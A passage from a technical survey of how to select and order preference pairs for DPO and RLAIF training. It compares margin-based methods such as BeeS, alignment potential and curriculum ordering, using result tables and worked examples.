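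Selecting pairs cuts the time by less than it cuts the data. On Skywork, scoring the pairs and running DPO on the selected tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full set. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training took about 13 of those 83 minutes and scoring took most of the other 70. Training on a random tenth would then take about 13 minutes in total, because it needs no scoring.

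### A gradient can be large and point the wrong way

Qi and colleagues write that a pair's weight in the DPO update, $\sigma(-m)$, peaks at one half when the margin $m$ is 0. The weight keeps rising as the margin falls below 0, so this is true only of data without negative margins. They assume such data, but then their choice to rank pairs by signed rather than absolute margin would make no difference.

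Their other argument concerns uncertainty. The entropy of the model's preference, which measures how undecided it is between the two responses, does peak at a margin of 0:

| Margin | Weight in the update | Entropy (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The weight and uncertainty arguments both favor pairs with smaller margins when the margin is positive, but they conflict when it is negative. At a margin of −3, the scoring model assigns a high probability to the label being wrong, so the pair has a high weight but low entropy. The signed ranking therefore selects first the pairs that the uncertainty argument does not support.

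One of their own results suggests that the pairs at the very front of the ranking are poor training data. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5 percent of pairs had an accuracy of 62.8 percent. Accuracy rose to 70.6 percent with the lowest 10 percent and peaked at 71.1 percent with the lowest 15 percent. Five percent of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the first two results. The second 5 percent seems to have made up for damage done by the first.

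Even a correct account of gradient size would leave out direction. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* measures both with an influence score,

$$I(d) = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}},\; \nabla_\theta \ell(d) \big\rangle,$$

the inner product of the gradient on a validation set and the gradient on the training pair $d$. The score is positive when an update on the pair also lowers the validation loss, and negative when it raises it. A confidently contradicted pair with a wrong label has a large gradient, but that gradient points away from what the rest of the data teaches.

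The experiment behind the score used 5,000 UltraFeedback training pairs and two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. After each epoch of DPO, the researchers sorted the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on one third at a time. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed their average margin below 0. Training on the highest third helped at first and then led to overfitting. Only training on the middle third steadily lowered the test loss.

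Influence and implicit margin had a correlation of 0.67 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Pairs with small margins therefore tended to have low influence even though the update gives them more weight, which is the opposite of what the gradient argument implies. The models had already trained on the pairs they scored, so memorization may have affected the correlation. The result also does not support keeping only the very easiest pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that a very small subset of easy pairs works less well than a moderately sized one.

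### A baseline called SDPO

In their DPO experiments, Qi and colleagues' method consistently beat a baseline that they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. This is only indirect evidence against dropping hard pairs, because the baseline as they describe it differs from Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO. SDPO chooses pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO ranks pairs by validation loss and uses no reward model. The baseline also keeps 10 percent of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50 percent of UltraFeedback.

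SDPO's length-controlled win rate equals that of the random tenth on SHP and is up to 2.1 points lower on the other three datasets. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the easy pairs clearly beat randomly ordered training on everything they tested. This difference suggests that the version of SDPO compared here lacks something from the original method, so the comparison doesn't test Selective DPO, at least as they published it.

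### Positive, near-zero and negative margins

Deng and colleagues come closest to testing both recommendations in one design. Besides the 2,000 pairs at the top of each ranking, they trained the same Llama model on 2,000 pairs from near zero and 2,000 from the bottom, for both external and implicit margins. These are the win rates:

| Training pairs | Summarization (%) | HH (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
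|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Full set | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on the most negative pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, mostly by a lot. With implicit margins on UltraFeedback, the most negative pairs gave 37 percent and random pairs gave 83 percent. Near-zero pairs also did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points, so ranking by absolute margin would not have made the hardest pairs better than random ones. The easiest pairs did better than random pairs in four of the six comparisons.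 They fell short with implicit margins on the summarization data and, narrowly, with the outside model on HH.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Ko and colleagues found in 2024 that training only on the pairs with large implicit margins beat training on all pairs across several model families, model sizes, loss functions and datasets, with Claude 3 as the judge.

Deng and colleagues also recorded how fast the model learned each subset. The training loss fell about as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and it stayed highest on the near-zero pairs. This counts against the capacity explanation, because a model that learns 2,000 contradicted pairs quickly has the capacity for them. The model learns a consistent preference from those pairs, but it is the reverse of the dataset's usual one. A high validation loss can therefore mean that a pair conflicts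 with the others rather than that it is too demanding. A lack of capacity is a more likely explanation for the near-zero pairs, although a real tie is just as hard to learn because there is no difference to find.

### What could reconcile the results

The results conflict most on UltraFeedback. Deng's most negative subset and Qi's selection both come from the low end of a ranking by signed implicit reward margin, but Deng's subset did 46 points worse than random pairs, while Qi's did slightly better.

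The two studies most likely got different results because they used different scoring models. Deng's small DPO model had been trained on pairs from UltraFeedback itself, so a strongly negative margin meant that a label went against the dataset's usual pattern. Qi used a scorer that someone else had trained. If it is right on only 60 percent of unfamiliar pairs and one label in six is wrong, about 23 percent of the labels it contradicts are wrong, compared with 17 percent of all labels. Selecting the pairs it contradicts would then give only slightly worse labels than selecting pairs at random. This selection may also favour pairs from which a model can learn something the scorer never learned, which could explain a small gain.

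Qi and colleagues also tried two other scorers, from the Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families, and the reward models trained on Skywork came within about a point of each other. They conclude that pairs hard for one model are generally hard for all. But all three scorers were outside models, so we don't know what a scorer trained on the target dataset would have done.

The subsets also differ in size. Deng's 2,000 pairs are about 3 percent of UltraFeedback, while Qi's tenth extends three times as far up the ranking, into pairs with better labels. The SHP results fit this account. Gao and colleagues compared the easier half with the whole dataset, so their result does not show how the hardest tenth would do against a random tenth.

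Under the capacity explanation, difficult pairs should have hurt Qi's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model most, yet it gained more over random selection than the 8-billion-parameter policy did. This may be because Gemma was learning to judge responses, while the policy was learning to write them. Gao and colleagues limit their principle to DPO, so their finding and Qi's Gemma result can both be true.

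A model's earlier training may also affect whether difficult pairs help. In an experiment with 6,000 pairs, Deng and colleagues selected pairs with very similar responses and compared them with random ones. On UltraFeedback, the selected pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, a length-controlled win rate of 28.2 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for random pairs. The version without that training gained only 1.6 points. On a second dataset, selection raised the Instruct model's win rate by 3.4 points and slightly lowered the other model's. A model that has already learned the obvious preferences may learn more from pairs that differ only slightly.

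Differences between judges and test set-ups are large enough to obscure these results. Gao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 18.2 percent for ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, apparently tested the same released model and got 9.4 percent, though the raw win rates were nearly the same. That gap of about 9 points is larger than most of the effects in dispute, so only comparisons within a single paper are of much use.

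### Newer tests, and a different loss for hard pairs

Pang and colleagues also ran an independent test of the claim that difficult pairs hurt DPO. They split the UltraFeedback pairs into three levels by the gap between the two responses' ratings from language models, then trained Llama-3-8B separately on 5,000 pairs from each level. Both the raw and length-controlled win rates fell as the gap narrowed.

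This confirms that close pairs make poor DPO data, but it doesn't quite replicate Gao and colleagues' result. A rating gap can't be negative, so the "hard" pairs here have close ratings, but never ratings that contradict the preference label. Gao and colleagues instead sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, and found that the distributions of GPT-4's rating gaps overlapped heavily across the three levels, as did those of ArmoRM's margins. The groups of pairs that the two papers found harmful are therefore probably quite different.

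Pang and colleagues blame a known side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement, in which training makes both responses less likely. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −40 to −50 and that of the rejected response falls from −42 to −62. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1 and the loss improves, even though the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response. This is especially likely to happen when the two responses are similar, because most of what lowers the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

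Their remedy, MixDPO, keeps the hard pairs and changes the loss. Pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5 go through ordinary DPO, in order from easy to hard. The remaining 7,387 pairs then go through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}),$$

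where $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. Pang and colleagues report that this beats DPO and a range of its variants on three benchmarks, most clearly on the length-controlled win rate. The idea suits close pairs well. If two responses are nearly equal in quality, the comparison between them carries little information, but either one may still be a good example to imitate. It suits contradicted pairs badly, because imitating a wrong chosen response is no improvement on preferring it. The gain may also owe something to the extra stage itself, which they say counteracts overly long answers.

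Other recent work extends the idea of dropping hard examples but does not test the original claim. *Learning More from Less* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues and applies the same principle to questions about charts, discarding pairs in which the original and altered charts look too much alike. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measures the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs, by the average reward of the model's responses, and finds that difficult prompts contribute little to alignment.

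*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses during training. It reports averages and variances over several random seeds and concludes that random selection is hard to beat, which is a useful warning for both camps. Qi reports leads of about a point over a random tenth of the data, but without repeated runs over several seeds. Gao's gains are much larger, but their benchmark table doesn't compare the easy half with a random half.

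## Combining the two signals

A developer who doesn't know which signal to trust can use both. The two kinds of margin correlate only weakly, so one may expose mistakes that the other misses. Two methods from 2025 combine them. Both favour pairs that an outside reward model separates clearly, but alignment potential favours those with a small implicit margin, while BeeS favours those with a large one.

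### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues build on the result, explained earlier, that a perfectly trained policy's implicit margin equals the true reward margin. With $\Delta$ for chosen minus rejected, this is

$$\Delta r^* = \Delta \hat r_{\theta^*}.$$

During training they are not yet equal, and the difference shows how far the policy still has to move on that pair:

$$M_1 = \lvert \Delta r^* - \Delta \hat r_\theta \rvert.$$

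Nobody can observe the true reward, so the method uses the scores $r$ of a reward model instead. It also drops the absolute value, because DPO only pushes the implicit margin up. Suppose the explicit margin is 1 and the implicit margin is 4. $M_1$ would be 3, which marks the pair as very useful for training, but DPO would only widen the gap between the two margins. The signed version, $M_+ = \Delta r - \Delta \hat r_\theta$, is −3 and puts the pair near the bottom of the ranking.

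The last step takes the absolute value of each margin separately, which gives the alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = \lvert \Delta r \rvert - \lvert \Delta \hat r_\theta \rvert.$$

### What the absolute values do

The mislabelled pair mentioned earlier, with margins of 6.2 and −5.5, is the reason for this last step. Its prompt contains the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and tells the model to output "No answer" if the plot doesn't include the answer, which it doesn't. ArmoRM nevertheless gave 11.2 to the answer "Impis" and 5.0 to a response explaining that there was no answer, so the wrong response became the chosen one. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the other response.

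Keeping the signs gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average signed score in the dataset. Taking absolute values gives 0.7, below the average alignment potential of about 1.3.

ArmoRM wrote the labels, so every explicit margin in this dataset is positive. $M_+$ and $M_{AP}$ are therefore identical when the policy agrees with the label, and differ by twice the size of the policy's margin when it disagrees. For the Zulu pair, that difference is 11.0. Because $M_{AP}$ uses absolute values, it scores each disagreement as if ArmoRM had preferred the same response as the policy. The Zulu pair is scored as if ArmoRM had preferred the correct response by 6.2. The policy already prefers that response by 5.5, so it would have only 0.7 left to learn.

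This is the wrong outcome if the policy is wrong. Suppose ArmoRM scores a correct multiplication 6.2 above an incorrect one, and the policy prefers the incorrect one by 5.5. The score is again 0.7, although the policy has more to learn from this pair than from almost any other. If the reward model is right on 70 percent of pairs and the policy on 60 percent, with unrelated mistakes, the reward model is right 61 percent of the time when they disagree. Most of the strongly disputed labels that the rule passes over would then be correct. Passing over these pairs may still be worthwhile, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy contradicts the label, so a wrong label among them does a lot of damage.

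The protection also depends on the policy clearly favoring one response. If it had favored neither response to the Zulu question, the score would have been 6.2, and the bad label would have ranked near the top.

Even on the Zulu pair, the policy's margin could reflect predictable wording rather than the correctness of the answer. To get around the cold start, Huang and colleagues use SimPO's implicit reward, which is based on the average log-probability per token. A single unexpected word such as "Impis" easily gets a low average, while a full sentence contains many predictable tokens that raise it. The same pattern appears in another of their examples, where a bare "1" gets −7.7 and an answer with an explanation gets −1.4.

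The substitution also means that the derivation explains the idea behind the score but doesn't fully justify the score in use. The two margins are equal at the optimum when the implicit reward is DPO's log ratio, but the proof doesn't carry over to a per-token average.

To check the absolute values on more than one pair, Huang and colleagues selected the top 10 percent of a dataset, once by $M_+$ and once by $M_{AP}$, and asked GPT-4 to judge a sample of 1,000 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with ArmoRM's labels more often on the $M_{AP}$ selection, for data from both a Gemma model and a Llama model. This supports ignoring the signs. The check didn't include a selection by reward distance alone, so it doesn't show that $M_{AP}$ selects cleaner labels than that distance does.

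### How much each margin counts

The balance between the margins depends on $\beta$. The score is $D - \beta G$, where $D$ is the reward distance and $G$ is the absolute implicit margin before multiplication by $\beta$. The ranking becomes a ranking by largest reward distance as $\beta$ approaches 0, and by smallest implicit margin as $\beta$ approaches infinity.

Take one pair with $D = 6$ and $G = 40$, and another with $D = 2$ and $G = 5$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, their scores are 2 and 1.5, so the first ranks higher. When $\beta$ is 0.2, the scores are −2 and 1, and the order reverses.

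Huang and colleagues divide each distance by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit one by a weight $\alpha$. They consider five values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 5, and their experiments use 0.5, 1, 2.5 or 5, depending on the model and dataset. If the two distances are unrelated, the implicit one accounts for 20 percent of the variation in the combined scores when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 96 percent when it is 5. The same method can therefore rank pairs very differently depending on the weight. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune $\alpha$ as a limitation.

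### Does alignment potential improve training?

The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, always training on the pair with the largest $M_1$ takes fewer than half as many steps as random choice to reach the same error. With $n$ possible responses to a single prompt, training on a random pair removes $1/n$ of the squared error on average, while training on the pair with the largest $M_1$ removes at least $2/n$. In simulations with ten responses, random choice took about six times as many steps.

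The theorem assumes that the true reward is known, that the learner picks a new pair after every update, and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. Huang and colleagues instead use a reward model that makes mistakes and score the pairs only once, and a language model shares its parameters across all responses. In addition, the proof covers $M_1$ but not $M_{AP}$, so it can't justify the absolute values.

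Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO on the top 40 percent of pairs by alignment potential, about 24,000. Training on these pairs rather than a random 40 percent raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs by large reward distance or by small implicit margin also beat random selection, but by less. Alignment potential stayed ahead when PairRM had labelled the data and when DPO replaced SimPO.

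They also applied the score to newly generated data. A method called eva selects pairs by reward distance, has a language model rewrite their prompts, and generates new pairs from the rewritten prompts. Huang and colleagues changed the order for their main experiments: they rewrote the prompts and generated the new pairs first, then selected among the new pairs, either by reward distance or by alignment potential. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

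| Training data | Llama, DPO (%) | Llama, SimPO (%) | Gemma, DPO (%) | Gemma, SimPO (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts | 29.80 | 28.45 | 54.00 | 56.90 |
| Plus 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts | 42.67 | 35.75 | 62.56 | 66.43 |
| Plus 10,000 new pairs, by reward distance | 39.97 | 41.12 | 63.32 | 66.78 |
| Plus 10,000 new pairs, by alignment potential | 42.82 | 43.76 | 63.88 | 66.85 |

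Comparing the last two rows shows that adding the policy's margin to the reward model's gains almost 3 points for Llama but at most 0.6 for Gemma. For Llama with DPO, ordinary UltraFeedback prompts did practically as well as the selected new data.

### BeeS

Deng and colleagues want large margins because label errors shrink the reward gap a model learns, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 3, so that people prefer the better one 95 percent of the time. If a random 10 percent of labels are reversed, that share falls to 86 percent, and a model that fits the labels learns a gap of about 1.8. Pairs with large margins are less likely to have reversed labels, so selecting them brings the learned gap back up.

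Their method estimates the margins from both signals, in three steps:

1. The Skywork reward model scores every pair, which gives the external margin. A small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs gives the implicit margin, without the factor $\beta$.
2. The clipped straight line described earlier converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1. With $p_{ex}$ and $p_{im}$ for the two results, the combined score is

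$$P = \frac{p_{ex}\,p_{im}}{p_{ex}\,p_{im} + (1-p_{ex})(1-p_{im})}.$$

3. The pairs with the highest combined scores become the training set, which can serve any target model.

The formula multiplies the two signals' odds. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1 and a probability of 0.3 is odds of 0.43 to 1, so together they give odds of 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.79. Two probabilities of 0.7 give odds of 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.84. Moderate support from both signals therefore ranks above strong support from one and mild opposition from the other.

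A more extreme value can reverse that order. For example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.3 combine to 0.95. An early version of the paper describes the rule as strict, giving low priority to any pair with a low margin on either signal, but this holds only if the other margin isn't very large.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula is correct only if the two signals are independent once we know which response is better. A weak overall correlation makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it. If both probabilities of 0.7 came from the same preference for long answers, the second would add no information, and the combined probability should stay at 0.7. The formula also assumes that a label is as likely to be wrong as right before we consider either signal. A different starting probability would multiply every pair's odds by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same.

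The linear mapping causes more trouble. If margins run from −2 to 10, it converts a margin of +2 to 0.33, and two such margins combine to 0.20. Both signals support the label, but the formula counts them as evidence against it. Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of +2 corresponds to 0.88, and two of them combine to 0.98.

With Bradley-Terry probabilities, however, the whole formula would simplify to

$$P = \sigma(m_{ex} + m_{im}),$$

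and ranking by $P$ would be the same as adding the two margins. The straight line is thus all that distinguishes BeeS from simple addition. Deng and colleagues compared the two in the early version, using 2,000 selected pairs. Multiplication had a win rate of 83.25 percent on summarization, against 63.75 for addition. The difference was much smaller on HH (87.25 against 85.25), and addition was slightly ahead on UltraFeedback (91.55 against 90.68). Addition may have done badly on summarization because a huge implicit margin can outweigh a poor external one, and implicit margins alone were a bad guide on that dataset.

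The line also allows probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which the logistic function never reaches. If one signal gives 1 and the other 0, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A pair at the upper limit on one signal gets a combined score of 1 if its other margin is −1.9, but no score if that margin is −2. This should rarely matter, since Deng and colleagues set the upper limit so that typically fewer than 30 pairs reach it. Keeping all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 would avoid the problem and give a pair at opposite limits a score of 0.5.

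### BeeS on a tenth of UltraFeedback

Deng and colleagues used each method to select 6,000 pairs, about 10 percent of the data, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with DPO. The Base version had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. The team used the original UltraFeedback dataset and a version with responses from Llama and labels from PairRM. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

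| Training pairs | Original, Base (%) | Original, Instruct (%) | Llama version, Base (%) | Llama version, Instruct (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Largest external margins | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| BeeS | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| Full set | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

BeeS beat training on the full set by 1.4 to 4.1 points with a tenth of the pairs. It beat the better single signal by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, less than the standard error of about 1.4 to 1.7 points for a single win rate on 805 prompts, and Deng and colleagues did not repeat the runs. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which signal would be better, since it was the implicit margin on the original data and the external margin on the Llama version. BeeS beat the worse signal by 2.7 to 3.8 points,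 so its main benefit is protection against choosing that signal.

The experiments with 2,000 pairs give the same impression, except on summarization. In the later version of the paper, BeeS scored 90.25 percent on HH, slightly below the implicit margin's 92.25, and 91.68 on UltraFeedback, slightly above the external margin's 91.18. On summarization, it scored 83.25 percent, 17 points more than the better single signal. With 400 test prompts, sampling error can't explain a lead that large, though an unusual training run might.

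The selection also worked for other models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 percent with BeeS and 18.0 percent with the full set. The rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 were 46.2 and 39.7 percent, but those for the 14-billion-parameter version were almost equal, at 50.2 and 50.0 percent. In online training, keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 new pairs per round raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate after three rounds from 44.5 to 48.5 percent.

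### Four pairs under both rules

Each of these four invented pairs has a large margin (+6) or a small one (+1) on each signal. Alignment potential weights the margins from the two signals equally, and BeeS again uses limits of −2 and 10.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential | BeeS score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A polite answer and an insult | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0.80 |
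| A correct and an incorrect multiplication | +6 | +1 | +5 | 0.40 |
| Two pancake recipes | +1 | +6 | −5 | 0.40 |
| Two similar greetings | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Alignment potential ranks the multiplication pair first, while BeeS ranks the insult pair first. For a developer who could keep only one, the multiplication pair is better if the policy can learn to multiply, because the policy already ranks the insult pair correctly. If the policy can't learn to multiply, the insult pair is safer. Alignment potential ranks the recipes last, below the greetings, because it counts the policy's strong preference as already more than the reward model supports. BeeS ranks the recipes level with the multiplication pair.

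Both rules give a score of 0 to a confident dispute, such as a pair with margins of +6 and −6, and alignment potential therefore ranks it well below the multiplication pair. But if the reward model rejects the label with a margin of −6 and the policy is undecided, with a margin of 0, alignment potential gives the pair +6, the highest score so far, while BeeS gives it 0. Such pairs can't occur in the data that Huang and colleagues used, because the reward model wrote the labels. On human-labelled data, a developer would have to remove or relabel the pairs with negative external margins before using alignment potential.

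Neither paper compares its rule with the other's, so there is no direct test of which is better. The conflict in the table may be less severe in practice, because the rules measure the implicit margin with different models. The same pair can have a large margin under one and a small margin under the other. BeeS uses a model trained on part of the dataset, and a large margin means that this model ranks the two responses as the label does. Alignment potential uses the untrained policy, and a small margin means that both responses are about equally predictable to it.

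BeeS also produces the same list for all target models, whereas alignment potential is recalculated for each policy. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* criticizes selection methods for overlooking the model in training, a criticism that therefore applies more to BeeS than to alignment potential.

### Later rules

The more recent *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also works with both the explicit and the implicit margin, but it uses the reward model to control DPO training for each pair rather than to select a subset of pairs.

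Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, combine two internal signals. They compute the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, first under the base model ($\delta_{base}$) and then under a copy trained on the full dataset ($\delta_{proxy}$). They remove a pair if

$$\delta_{base} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_{proxy} < \delta_{base}.$$

For example, a pair that goes from −3 to −5 is removed, but one that goes from −3 to −1 stays. The second condition is the same as a negative implicit margin with the base model as reference. It is good evidence of a conflict with the rest of the data, since the copy moved away from the label even though it had trained on that pair. The first condition is less informative because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities, so it often selects pairs whose chosen response is longer.

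A second filter is meant to thin out pairs whose margins remain small after training. It keeps each pair with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lvert\delta_{proxy}\rvert - \tau}{\gamma}\right)\right],$$

where $\tau$ sets the threshold and $\gamma$ the steepness. As printed, this does the opposite. With $\tau = 10$ and $\gamma = 5$, it keeps 98 percent of pairs with a margin of 0 and 2 percent of pairs with a margin of 20. The minus sign before the hyperbolic tangent is presumably a mistake, and anyone who reuses the formula should check it against the code. Ru and colleagues report average gains of 3.4 percent in length-controlled win rate and 5.2 percent in raw win rate for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Those gains come from the filters together with a new way of composing batches and an extra loss term.

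*Data-DPO* (2026) also combines internal and external signals, but it selects general post-training examples rather than preference pairs. It trains a scorer to predict which examples suit the target model. It then chooses examples one at a time, using that score, an external quality score and how much each example adds to the variety of those already chosen. Alignment potential and BeeS score each pair separately and don't account for variety, so if a dataset contains fifty near-copies of one high-scoring pair, either rule will select all fifty.

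## The two signals compared as guides to training order

Alignment potential and BeeS use the two signals to choose which pairs to train on. A curriculum trains on every pair and uses a signal only to set the order, so the model still trains on a pair that the signal misjudges, but too early or too late. Lin and colleagues built the same curriculum with an internal signal and with an external one, and tested which produced the better policy.

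They used three base models (Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B) and three tasks. Harmlessness and helpfulness take their prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, and summarization takes its Reddit posts from OpenAI's. Each run goes as follows:

1. The base model writes two responses to every prompt, and LLaMA-3.3-70B labels one of them as better.
2. A scoring model measures the reward distance of each pair.
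3. A new reward model trains on the pairs in four equal stages, from the largest distances to the smallest.
4. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy to earn high scores from that reward model.
5. GPT-4o compares the policy's responses with the base model's on 1,000 prompts.

Internal ordering uses distances from the reward model being trained, external ordering uses distances from TextEval-Llama3.1-70B, and implicit ordering uses distances from the policy's log ratios. The baseline, conventional RLAIF, trains on the same kind of pairs in no particular order.

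The stage plots confirm that the scored curricula began with the largest distances. An early version of the paper says they began with the smallest, which would put the hardest pairs first, but a later version corrects this.

### Results on randomly sampled pairs

These are the policies' win rates in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Base model and task | No curriculum | Internal | External | Implicit |
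|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 83 ± 4 | 90 ± 2 | 88 ± 3 | 86 ± 3 |
| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 86 ± 2 | 88 ± 2 | 87 ± 2 | 85 ± 1 |
| Gemma 2B, summarization | 80 ± 1 | 85 ± 2 | 86 ± 1 | 82 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 8B, harmlessness | 88 ± 3 | 89 ± 2 | 85 ± 2 | 90 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 8B, helpfulness | 90 ± 4 | 91 ± 2 | 87 ± 3 | 90 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 8B, summarization | 85 ± 2 | 90 ± 1 | 89 ± 3 | 87 ± 2 |
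| Qwen 32B, harmlessness | 91 ± 2 | 93 ± 1 | 90 ± 3 | 94 ± 1 |
| Qwen 32B, helpfulness | 93 ± 3 | 94 ± 1 | 91 ± 2 | 93 ± 1 |
| Qwen 32B, summarization | 90 ± 2 | 92 ± 2 | 93 ± 1 | 91 ± 3 |

Internal ordering has a higher mean than external ordering in seven of the nine rows, and its average lead is 1.8 points. External ordering leads only on summarization, by one point with both Gemma and Qwen.

The ranges for internal and external ordering overlap or touch in every row, which at first looks like a tie. But an average of five runs varies less than a single run. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

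$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}.$$

For LLaMA on harmlessness, internal ordering leads by 4 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so the lead is roughly three standard errors. Internal ordering also leads by more than two standard errors on helpfulness with LLaMA and on both tasks with Qwen. The other five gaps, including the two that favour external ordering, could easily be due to chance.

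External ordering also falls below the baseline in those same four rows, by 1 to 3 points. None of these shortfalls reaches two standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show that ordering by TextEval does harm, only that an order produced by a 70-billion-parameter scorer can have no visible benefit. On summarization, though, external ordering beats the baseline by 6, 4 and 3 points, all above two standard errors.

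Summarization is also the only one of the three tasks on which Lin and colleagues had checked TextEval's distances against annotators' confidence. Deng and colleagues found a similar split with a different outside reward model. Selecting data with it helped a lot on summarization and not at all on HH. Two experiments are limited evidence, but they suggest that a developer should test an outside scorer on the target data before sorting by it.

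The external signal may be weaker partly because reward distance ignores the label, so the first stage can include pairs that TextEval firmly ranks against their labels. The reward model in training learns from LLaMA's labels, so after the first stage its own rankings should conflict with them less often. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a curriculum that uses the sign of the margin as well as its size. It trains a process reward model, which scores single steps of reasoning, on pairs of a good and a bad step. It discards every pair in which the bad step scores higher and sorts the rest into four bins by margin. Applying the same rule to TextEval's margins would show how much of the external signal's weakness comes from pairs where TextEval disagrees with the label.

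TextEval scores each pair once, while the reward model in training updates its distances as it learns. The advantage of internal ordering could therefore come from using the model's own scores or from updating them during training. To separate these explanations, researchers could score all the pairs with a finished copy of the reward model and keep that order fixed.

*AdaCuRL* (2025) also found that, in reinforcement learning with accuracy rewards, the learner's own difficulty estimates gave better results than those of a stronger outside model. The experiment didn't use preference pairs, so it is stronger evidence for using the learner's estimates in general than for using them to order preference pairs.

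Implicit and external ordering did about equally well on average, beating the baseline by 1.3 and 1.1 points respectively. Implicit ordering was the weakest of the three orders for Gemma on every task, but it had the highest mean on harmlessness for LLaMA and Qwen. On average, it trailed internal ordering by 3.3 points with Gemma and 0.3 with Qwen. The gap may have narrowed because larger policies give more useful log ratios, but the three models also come from different families.

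All these win rates are against the base model, which is easy to beat. With Constitutional AI, an older form of RLAIF and the weakest method in the paper, Gemma's reward model matched human harmlessness labels only 55 percent of the time, yet the resulting policy beat its base model in 79 percent of comparisons. Reward accuracy would test the training orders more directly, but Lin and colleagues report it only for Curriculum-RLAIF and the methods without a curriculum.

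### Difficulty built in by prompting

Curriculum-RLAIF, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, orders pairs by the instructions behind their responses instead of scoring them. Suppose a user asks what to do about a boss who is always mean. The four stages would contain these kinds of pairs:

| Stage | Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written under an instruction to be helpful | Written under an instruction to be unhelpful | The instructions |
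| 2 | Ordinary | Written under an instruction to be unhelpful | The instructions |
| 3 | Written under an instruction to be helpful | Ordinary | The instructions |
| 4 | Ordinary | Ordinary | LLaMA-3.3-70B |

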